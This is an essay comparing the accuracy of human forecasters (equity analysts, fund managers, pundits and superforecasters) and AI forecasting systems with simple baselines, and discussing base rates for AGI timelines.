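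Forecasting how far a measure will rise is more like forecasting film takings. Scores, revenue and time horizons can change by large multiples, and knowing the latest value and recent growth rate, both public, probably removes most of the error. An AI forecaster could therefore beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin, as Cotra did, and still improve on the trend as little as the film market improved on a model using screen counts and search volume. The analogy breaks down when the pace of progress changes. Goel and colleagues could fit their model to 96 other films released within about a year, but AI has only one history, and a trend fitted to it may fail just when a forecast matters most. Someone who foresaw the change would add much more to the trend than a film expert adds to the model.

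Astral Codex Ten suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may be "the opposite of a sports game", because someone who fully understood AI and economics might know almost everything relevant to the answer. That would make the question predictable in principle, but not necessarily by any living forecaster. The *New York Times* editor got his results every week, yet he did no better than the home-team rule, even though the market forecast the same games more accurately. People who forecast AI often wait a year or more to find out whether they were right, so they have had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

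## Equity analysts, fund managers and market forecasters

Banks and brokers employ equity analysts to study companies and publish forecasts of their profits and share prices. Fund managers use similar judgements to invest their clients' money, and newsletter writers and strategists predict where the whole stock market will go. Economists have compared these professionals' results with simple rules since the 1930s, so finance has a much longer record of scored predictions than AI does. Analysts have a modest advantage over simple rules in forecasting profits over the next year, but hardly anyone has one in forecasting share prices.

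### Company profits

Analysts usually forecast earnings per share, which is a company's profit divided by the number of its shares. The no-change forecast is that next year's figure will equal last year's. Researchers have found it hard to improve on this forecast with formulas that use only past profits. Analysts can also draw on news about the company, its industry and the economy. *The Superiority of Analyst Forecasts as Measures of Expectations* (Brown and Rozeff, 1978) found that analysts beat such formulas in a sample of 50 companies from 1972 to 1975.

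Later studies also found that analysts were more accurate than simple rules, but only by a small margin. Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010) review a dozen of these studies in a draft of *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings*. In one, Fried and Givoly (1982) studied forecasts made about eight months before the end of each company's financial year. The analysts' average error was 16.4% of the actual profit, compared with 19.3% for a rule that extended the company's past growth and 20.3% for a forecast of no change. The analysts' error was therefore about 15% smaller than the growth rule's.

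Bradshaw and colleagues thought other researchers had read too much into results from a few hundred large, stable companies. For 10,919 companies between 1983 and 2008, they compared analysts' average forecasts with a forecast that profits would not change. Among forecasts made in the month a company announced its profits, the analysts' were closer to the actual figure by $2.82 per $100 of share price. The table gives the same measure for earlier forecasts, and a negative number means the no-change forecast was closer.

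| Months before the announcement | All companies | Companies new to the database | Companies in it for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +$0.35 | +$0.18 | +$0.41 |
| 23 | −$0.14 | −$0.56 | +$0.03 |
| 35 | −$0.41 | −$1.16 | −$0.12 |

At 11 months, analysts' errors were about 12% smaller than those of the no-change forecast for the established companies and 4% smaller for the new ones. Small companies were also harder for analysts to forecast. For companies with low sales, the no-change forecast at 23 months was closer than the analysts' by almost $1.50 per $100 of share price.

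Even the $2.82 overstates the analysts' skill. By the month of the announcement, a company has already published three of the year's four quarterly results, while the no-change forecast is about a year old. When Bradshaw and colleagues updated the no-change forecast every quarter, the analysts' largest lead fell to $0.62. Most of their advantage just before the announcement therefore came from recent figures that anyone could have looked up. A fair test of AI forecasters should also update the baseline, so that a forecast revised in November is compared with a baseline from November rather than January.

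Brown, Hagerman and colleagues (1987), in *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings*, traced analysts' advantage over time-series models to two sources. Analysts make better use of the information available when the model produces its forecast, and they publish later, after more information has come out. Both sources matter less for forecasts further ahead. Suppose a company's profit changes every quarter by an independent random amount, and an analyst knows only the next change in advance. Her forecast for one quarter ahead has no error. For four quarters ahead, she doesn't know three of the four changes, and because independent changes partly cancel, her typical error is √3 ÷ √4 of that of a forecast that assumes no change, or 13% smaller. For twelve quarters ahead, it is √11 ÷ √12, or only 4% smaller.

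Fading alone would shrink the analyst's lead towards zero but not below it. The no-change forecast would be more accurate than hers only if she also made a systematic mistake. In this example, forecasts that are too high by more than one typical quarterly change would be enough. Real analysts do tend to be too optimistic, and Bradshaw and colleagues found the bias was much larger at longer ranges.

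In a study published in 2012, the most accurate forecasts for two or three years ahead came from simply extrapolating analysts' own forecasts for the first year. Analysts knew something about the coming year, but extrapolating from that knowledge predicted later years better than their explicit forecasts did. If AI is similar, a forecaster's prediction for next year may deserve more weight than their prediction for three years from now.

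Profits may also be unusually easy to forecast. Managers give analysts guidance about what to expect and have some discretion over the profit they report, so they can bring the forecast and the result closer together. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast this with interest rates and economic growth, where several studies found statistical models more accurate than experts. Staff at AI companies have an advantage similar to the managers' when they forecast their own next model, but outside forecasters don't.

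### The stock market and its gurus

Alfred Cowles checked financial publications' predictions for 1928 to mid-1932 and concluded in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933) that they showed no evidence of skill. According to the findings quoted in Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, about 7,500 recommendations of individual shares by 16 financial services did 1.43% a year worse than the average share. Another 24 publications predicted the direction of the market, and a reader who followed them would have done 4% a year worse than the average of all random forecasts. The best of the 24 did little better than the luckiest of 24 random guessers would have done.

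Four and a half years is a short test, so *Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) followed 11 of the forecasters for 10 to 15½ years. Cowles turned each forecast into a portfolio, with all the money in shares if the forecast was fully bullish, all in cash if it was fully bearish, and half in each if it was doubtful. Random forecasts would on average keep half the money in shares, and the 11 forecasters beat that by only 0.2% a year. The best was 6.0% a year ahead and the worst 5.6% behind. Cowles warned that the best of 11 people with no ability could also look successful.

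Analysts' target prices, which are forecasts of share prices in 12 months, haven't been accurate either. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, examined target prices from 2000 to 2009. Only 38% of shares were at or above the target at the end of the 12 months, though 64% reached it at some point. If a target were the analyst's median forecast, about half of shares would finish at or above it. The targets implied returns 15 percentage points higher than investors received, and were too high or too low by an average of 45%.

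Analysts did better in *Target Price Accuracy* (Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker, 2012), which found that across 16 countries their target prices were at least as accurate as a naive baseline in 74.5% of cases. However, the baseline assumed that each share would repeat its previous year's return, so a share that had just doubled was expected to double again. Trend extrapolation is a weak baseline for shares, though it is a strong one for AI benchmarks, which have risen steadily.

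*Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, re-analysed about 6,600 predictions that 68 well-known forecasters had made about the whole market. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, had already marked each prediction right or wrong, and 48% were right. Bailey and colleagues ranked the forecasters by a weighted score in which a specific prediction for more than nine months ahead counted eight times as much as a vague one for the next few weeks. They concluded that most forecasters did about as well as chance and that a few did very well.

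It is hard to tell whether those few had skill. John Buckingham, who topped the weighted ranking, made only 17 predictions and got ten right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 31% of the time. Ken Fisher's record is stronger, with about 80 right out of 120. If those were 120 independent coin tosses, the chance of any of 68 people doing as well would be around 1%.

But a guru who predicts the next six months every few weeks is largely repeating himself, so his record should be judged by its effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would provide as much evidence. If Fisher's 120 predictions were equivalent to only 40 independent ones, and every other guru also had 40, there would be roughly a 73% chance that at least one of the 68 would match his success rate by luck.

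CXO Advisory has continued to grade market forecasters, and its *Evidence-based investing research* (2026) counts 1,222 predictions since 2022, of which 42% had proved right by 2 December 2026. Always predicting a rise on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time. Only one of the 21 forecasters with a grade beat that rate: Ed Yardeni, who was right on 71% of 51 predictions. Someone with a true success rate of 62% would do at least as well about one time in eight, so the best of 21 people could easily have done it by luck. Of the eight forecasters who also appeared in the earlier study, three had been right more than half the time then, and all three have been wrong more often than right since 2022.

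### Luck and skill in investment funds

Fund managers have a clearer goal than gurus, which is to earn more than an index such as the S&P 500, a list of 500 large American companies. Some always succeed for several years running, but with more than a thousand funds, luck alone would produce a few impressive records. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried to work out how many. They used the monthly returns of American share funds from 1984 to 2006 and proceeded as follows:

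1. For each fund, they estimated alpha: its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market, to small companies and to shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets.
2. They removed alpha from the fund's returns. This left an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs but no skill.
3. They drew months at random, with repeats allowed, to give the imaginary funds new histories, and estimated alpha again. Any alpha that appeared was luck.
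4. They did this 10,000 times to learn how good the best funds, and how bad the worst, would look if no manager had any skill.
5. They compared the real funds with the imaginary ones, after dividing each alpha by its margin of error so that erratic funds wouldn't dominate the extremes.

Before costs, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse, so some managers' decisions add to returns and others' reduce them. The results fit a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year in true alpha, the part of a fund's excess return that isn't luck. Fewer than 16% of managers would add more than 1.25% a year, and only about 2.3% would add more than 2.5%. Few funds had enough skill to cover what they charged. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

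A 1.25% difference in skill is very hard to detect in one fund's record. Cochrane, in teaching notes on the paper, explains that the effect of luck on an average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years. If luck moves a fund's return by 5% in a typical year, it moves the 16-year average by 5% ÷ √16 = 1.25%, as much as skill does, so about half of the variation between funds would still come from luck. Fama and French could detect skill only because they had over a thousand funds to compare.

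S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S.* (2026) finds that 67% of active funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, after 79% did in the whole of 2025. Fees aren't the only reason, because 67% of the large-company accounts that managers ran for institutions in 2025 trailed the index even before fees, according to the firm's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

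Most managers can be unlucky in the same year, for example if a few giant companies that they avoided do well, but their results are no better over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that only 10.5% of funds investing in a mix of large American companies survived and beat their passive equivalents over ten years. Among funds specializing in fast-growing large companies, the figure was 5%.

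### The case for lasting skill

Investors' returns may be the wrong measure of a fund manager's skill. If investors notice a good manager, they put more money into the fund until it is too big for the manager's best ideas, and the return falls to an ordinary level. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore measured how many dollars each fund extracted from the market. The average was about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years. Fama and French reject most of the predictions of an earlier model built on the idea that inflows reduce returns. But Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's own test can fail to detect funds with large and genuine alphas.

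Analysts also differ in accuracy. Bilinski and colleagues found that analysts who had set accurate target prices in the past continued to do so, and that those who specialized in fewer countries were more accurate. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang also found lasting differences, but described them as economically weak. An investor could expect only a little help from choosing analysts by their record.

Even Cowles found an exception in the most successful of his 11 forecasters. He traced its record back to 1903, and over 40 years its advice would have earned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% from holding the shares in the Dow Jones index. He had picked the forecaster for its results after 1928, so the earlier decades were a fair test. It waited until the market seemed to have turned, then bet that the new direction would last. Cowles calculated that a mechanical version of this method, buying after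 a month of rising prices and selling after a month of falling ones, would also have made substantial gains, though he chose the monthly interval with hindsight. The best human record in his study may therefore be due in good part to a form of trend extrapolation.

The record of William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, looks better when returns are adjusted for risk. Cowles found that 45 of Hamilton's 90 predicted changes in the market were right, and that his advice would have earned 12% a year when the index earned 15.5%. In *The Dow Theory*, Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998) re-examined the same editorials and adjusted the returns for risk. They found that Hamilton's timing from 1902 to 1929 was good, because following his advice carried much less risk than holding the index.

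### Why AI may be different

Poor forecasts in finance may be weak evidence about AI forecasting, partly because share prices, like prices in prediction markets, already reflect public knowledge. Economists call such a market efficient. Only surprises move its prices, so somebody who understands a company perfectly may still have no idea whether its shares will beat the market.

Forecasting profits differs from forecasting share prices. If every analyst expects a chip maker's profits to double, the share price rises today and the bargain disappears, but the profits can still double. Benchmark scores and time horizons are like profits in this respect, because everyone can forecast next year's time horizon from the same public trend and be right. Fund managers can't all beat the market, since, as Fama and French point out, one active investor's gain is another's loss before costs. The record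 of profit forecasts is therefore a better guide to AI forecasting than fund managers' returns, and it suggests a modest lead over simple rules for about a year and little or none after two. Market efficiency doesn't excuse people who claim to foresee something about AI that investors have missed, since market prices do test that claim.

The other reason is that forecasters in finance are often paid for things other than accuracy. Bradshaw and Brown, cited by Bilinski and colleagues, argue that the accuracy of target prices affects neither analysts' pay nor their careers. Between 1928 and 1943, the publications Cowles studied made 4,712 bullish forecasts and 1,085 bearish ones, although the market ended the period a third lower than it began. He suggested that readers prefer good news and that a gloomy forecaster would struggle to stay in business. CXO Advisory suspects that forecasters are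 also tempted to make extreme predictions, because these attract attention and customers.

Somebody who only wanted to be right might do better than these people. But some AI forecasters have similar incentives. The head of an AI company who predicts AGI while raising money is in much the same position as an analyst whose bank wants a company's business, and a dramatic scenario can attract readers just as a predicted crash does. Incentives also can't explain why fund managers do badly, because good returns bring in clients. Market efficiency is the more convincing explanation.

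Neither market efficiency nor the incentive to sell forecasts accounts for overconfidence. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked the finance chiefs of American companies for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. The ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the middle of each range, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%. An efficient market makes returns hard to predict, but the finance chiefs could have allowed for that by giving wider ranges. They also weren't selling forecasts to the public. AI timelines come as ranges too, and forecasters could make the same mistake with them even without Wall Street's incentives.

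## Pundits, experts and superforecasters on world events

When Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s, almost no political event had a market price, so an expert on the Soviet Union had more room to beat a simple rule than a stock picker did. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that Tetlock had noticed respected analysts disagreeing deeply about the course of the cold war, so he wrote down their predictions and waited. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, then looked for people who could do better.

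### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), they averaged more than 12 years' experience, and over 20 years they gave him 82,361 probabilities. He asked, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. Each question had three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. *Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

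Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination and compared them with several baselines. The crudest, the "dart-throwing chimpanzee", gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Others used base rates or assumed that the recent past would continue, and the most elaborate were formal statistical models.

The experts barely beat random guessing. They did worse than the rules that extended the recent past, and far worse than the statistical models. Collins concludes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that political observers who know the base rates should just predict the most common outcome. The experts were also overconfident. Events they called impossible, or nearly so, happened 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Still, their strongest opinions contained some information, since 15% is well below the one in three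 expected from random guessing and about 75% is well above it.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. One reason is that the chimpanzee benefits from the question writer's knowledge. Someone who sets the boundaries at 1.75% and 3.25% already knows what growth usually looks like, so giving each range a one-third chance is a reasonable forecast.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the pseudonymous "technicalities", Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, points out that the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's book had doctorates too, but worked on other regions or subjects. A popular version of the story describes them as well-read amateurs who matched the experts. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the experts. Knowledge did help, but most of the benefit came well before the level of a specialist, much as two or three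 facts supplied most of the accuracy in forecasts of football and films.

Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they thought, using Isaiah Berlin's categories of hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big theory to everything, while foxes knew many small things, combined conflicting evidence, remembered their mistakes and changed their minds more readily. The foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, though the statistical models still beat them. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* credits the foxes with "modest but real predictive insight". Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, says the media prefer hedgehogs because they tell simpler stories with more confidence, so the experts the public hears from most may be among the worst forecasters.

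All these people worked alone, without training or practice in forecasting. Their record shows that spending a career on a subject isn't enough to make someone good at forecasting it. It leaves open whether people chosen and trained to forecast could do better.

### Selection, training and teams

IARPA's forecasting tournament tested this from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters got little credit for stating the obvious. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, by Urtubey De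 Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, reports that the project was 35 to 72% more accurate than the four rival teams.

Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different treatments, which let them measure the effects of training and teamwork separately. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that a tutorial lasting about an hour made people roughly 10% more accurate for the rest of the year, and that people in teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. Like Karvetski's figure, these gains are relative to other people rather than to a base rate.

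At the end of each year, the project also named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. There would be a top 2% even if only luck separated the volunteers, but then only about 2% of the superforecasters would have made the top 2% again the following year. Tetlock and Gardner put the real figure at about 70%.

They also give a correlation of about 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. If luck plays an equal part in both years, lasting differences between forecasters account for about 65% of the variation in their accuracy in a single year. On Cochrane's assumptions about fund managers, it would take about 30 years of returns for lasting differences to account for the same share. Skill is easier to detect in forecasts of world events because each forecaster answers many questions a year and the best are much more accurate than the rest.

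This is the best evidence that some people forecast better than others for reasons other than luck, but some superforecasters may have stayed at the top because they had good teammates. After naming them, the project put them in teams with one another, and Tetlock and Gardner say they then became 50% more accurate. Lasting differences can also come from effort rather than foresight. A volunteer who revises her forecasts every week will beat one who enters a number and forgets about it, and she will probably do so again next year. The researcher David Manheim has argued that superforecasting amounts to intelligence, open-mindedness and caring about the result.

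A 2022 paper quoted by Yagudin complicates the story about foxes. It found that asking forecasters about their expertise or thinking patterns did not help predict who would be consistently accurate. Testing their reasoning ability and tracking how they revised their forecasts were more promising, and comparing their forecasts with the group's consensus was the most promising. Somebody looking for good AI forecasters should therefore give more weight to how people revise their forecasts than to how they describe themselves.

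### The claim about intelligence analysts

The project's most famous result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. The claim first appeared in November 2013, when David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* wrote that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average analyst. People usually trace the figure to a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and his colleagues. That study can't be the only source, because fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when Ignatius's article came out.

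Goldstein compared forecasts on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The intelligence agencies' internal prediction market had an average error score of 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, or 34.7% lower. The gap is real, but it doesn't measure the difference between superforecasters and analysts.

The project's figure came from pooling the forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, using the weighting and adjustment that Tetlock credits for part of his team's success. The analysts used a prediction market that apparently had few trades, and such markets tend to do worse than a well-weighted average. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The unweighted, unadjusted average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Technicalities and colleagues therefore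 attribute part of the 34.7% to the method of combining forecasts. Goldstein also picked the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting subjects they knew. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl points out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. He also cites evidence that people give secret information too much weight because it is secret, so access to it could make their forecasts worse.

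Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no direct comparison exists and offer an indirect one. The following year, superforecasters traded in their own market, which was about as accurate as the project's best method. If that method beat the analysts' market by 34.7%, superforecasters using a market might have done so too. But this comparison combines results from two years and two sets of questions, and the superforecasters' market and the best method may have differed in accuracy by an amount too small to detect.

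Even so, volunteers with no secret information did about as well as professionals when both groups used the same kind of market. Few studies compare forecasters and experts directly. Technicalities and colleagues found only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished study in which the forecasters were about 3% better. The team was 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple models, but thought that expertise might matter more in complex subjects such as machine learning.

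### Superforecasters against AI systems

Since 2024, researchers have compared AI systems with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute (whose president is Tetlock), regularly gives AI systems new questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The first paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), found that leading models did worse than superforecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they seemed to do better than the human crowd but still did worse than the experts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead.

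By July 2026, superforecasters no longer had a clear lead over AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford gives the scores as of October on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special preparation a little over 61.

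The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and ordinary people's 62.8 to about 0.138. Measured against a baseline of always forecasting 50%, their skill scores are about 0.61 and 0.45. That baseline is too easy to beat, as it was for Metaculus's professionals.

The market price is a much harder baseline to beat. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, re-analysed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. On the 57 resolved questions that superforecasters had answered, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Their error was 17% lower, even though the price they had seen was ten days older. Of 527 entries, almost all AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for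 the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

Most of the AI systems' apparent skill on these questions may come from seeing the market price. When ForecastBench ran its own basic models without the price, they scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the score of about 71 they would have got by copying it.

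Good Judgment published another comparison with market prices in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the eve of the election, its forecasts for 16 races had a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. But the superforecasters had been more confident than the market in the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats did very well that night. Because the races depend on the same national mood, they amount to far fewer than 16 independent questions.

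Alexander's comparison of sport with world events lacked the share of yes/no questions that resolve yes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a share of 33%, close to the site's usual 30%. Always forecasting 33% would give a Brier score of about 0.22. The professionals beat a 50% guess by 0.13, which implies a score of about 0.12. If the proportions are similar in both sets of questions, the professionals remove nearly half of the base rate's error, far more than the betting market does in American football.

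| Forecasters | Baseline | Forecasters' Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus professionals (approximate) | Always 33% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Superforecasters, 57 ForecastBench questions | Market price | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| Superforecasters, 16 Senate races | Polymarket price | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.15 |

Even the first row makes the professionals look better than they should, because a single base rate for all questions is a crude benchmark. Someone who looked up how often central banks cut interest rates and how often governments fall would do better than 0.22 without needing much judgement.

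### Are the machines level?

Good Judgment rejects the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Hatch objects that the two sides answered different questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, while AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. Many questions also favour a system that can search databases quickly. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent complains that enough AI entries will eventually produce a winner by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that made the comparison also concedes that it gets less reliable over time.

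The published index is awkward to use for this comparison because it rescales everyone's scores as new questions get harder. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an easier mix of market questions and found almost no effect, which weakens one part of Good Judgment's objection. The check doesn't show how superforecasters would do on today's questions with today's tools. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post objected that the benchmark is unfair to the models, because it compares one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median tends to beat its individual members. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

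Metaculus avoids the main problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. Its ten professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it, while the AI systems answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. A team of the ten best AI systems, chosen for their performance on other questions, competes with the professionals. The score for a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

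The AI team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the four seasons between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 22% more probability than the AI team did, such as 61% instead of 50%. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring.

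Scott Alexander now says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Metaculus's results support "equals" better than "beats". Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events because most of the remaining error is irreducible. Two close results in a row are consistent with their prediction, but also with AI systems being in the process of overtaking people.

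AI systems seem to gain a great deal from base rates. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) argues that people often use judgement only because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies. One system, built by Preseen, a company De Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If he's right, some of superforecasters' judgement was a quick substitute for better base rates.

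### Where skill appeared, and whether AI progress is similar

Most of the questions on which people showed skill resolved within a year. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers looking 100 days ahead, but that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's first study fell towards chance by about five years out. The newer contests cover even shorter periods. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest ranges. Next year's benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue are within the range over which people have shown skill, but most dates for AGI are beyond it. Tetlock's later work on long-range forecasts is the main evidence on whether that matters.

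The number and variety of questions also helped. A superforecaster who misjudged Syria could still be right about the euro, so a year's score averaged over many separate judgements. Questions about AI are easy to write in large numbers, but many depend on how fast the whole field is moving. Somebody who guessed in early 2025 that the faster trend would last would have been right about time horizons, benchmarks and revenue together, and might look highly skilled because of one good guess. Telling a skilled forecaster from a lucky optimist would take several years in which the trend changes direction.

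AI forecasters get better feedback than most of Tetlock's experts did. Companies release new models every few weeks, and forecasters can check some predictions within months. But they can check year-end forecasts only once a year.

The least certain condition is a usable base rate. Past years give a reasonable starting point for forecasting clashes in the South China Sea or elections in Ethiopia. Unprecedented events have no comparable starting point, and even enthusiasts hesitate to trust forecasts of them. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He has not given up on the treaty, which his own movement is working for, because he thinks such systems are not good at this kind of question. He admits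 that it looks bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

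## Which base rate applies to AI

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AGI could count the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build it, look at what became of comparable technologies, or extend AI's own recent progress. These methods can lead to very different expectations. Counting failures can give a less than 3% chance of AGI in the next ten years. If the latest trend continues, by the end of 2028 AI will succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person 16 months.

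### Seventy years without success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer, the rule of succession, was (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. By the same rule, if something has failed to happen N times in a row, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(N + 2).

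Most people date AI research to a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years of failure up to 2020. The rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the very first year. Someone who believed that in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within a decade. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, 1/k. After n years of failure, the formulas are:

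Chance next year = 1/(k + n)

Chance within the next m years = m/(k + n + m − 1)

The second formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure in each year. With k = 300 and n = 70, the chance of ten more years of failure is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 369/379, so the chance of success in those ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Chance next year | Ten-year chance, counting from 1956 | Ten-year chance, counting from 2012 |
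|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 40% |

The last column is for people who count only the era of modern neural networks, which many would date from about 2012. Under Laplace's rule, using only that era more than triples the answer.

For someone who initially put the chance of AGI at 1 in 300 per year, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that the failure so far isn't strong evidence against AGI by 2036. To put the chance of AGI by then much below 5%, a person would need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

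The forecast depends almost entirely on k, and history doesn't give us a value for it. Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for k by looking at broad classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He also had to decide what counts as one attempt. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year is an attempt, 8% if attempts depend on the amount of research done, and 15% if they depend on computing power. The last two are higher because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which means more attempts in the same years.

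Davidson averaged over such versions, using weights he set by intuition, and got about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036, and he describes the inputs as highly subjective.

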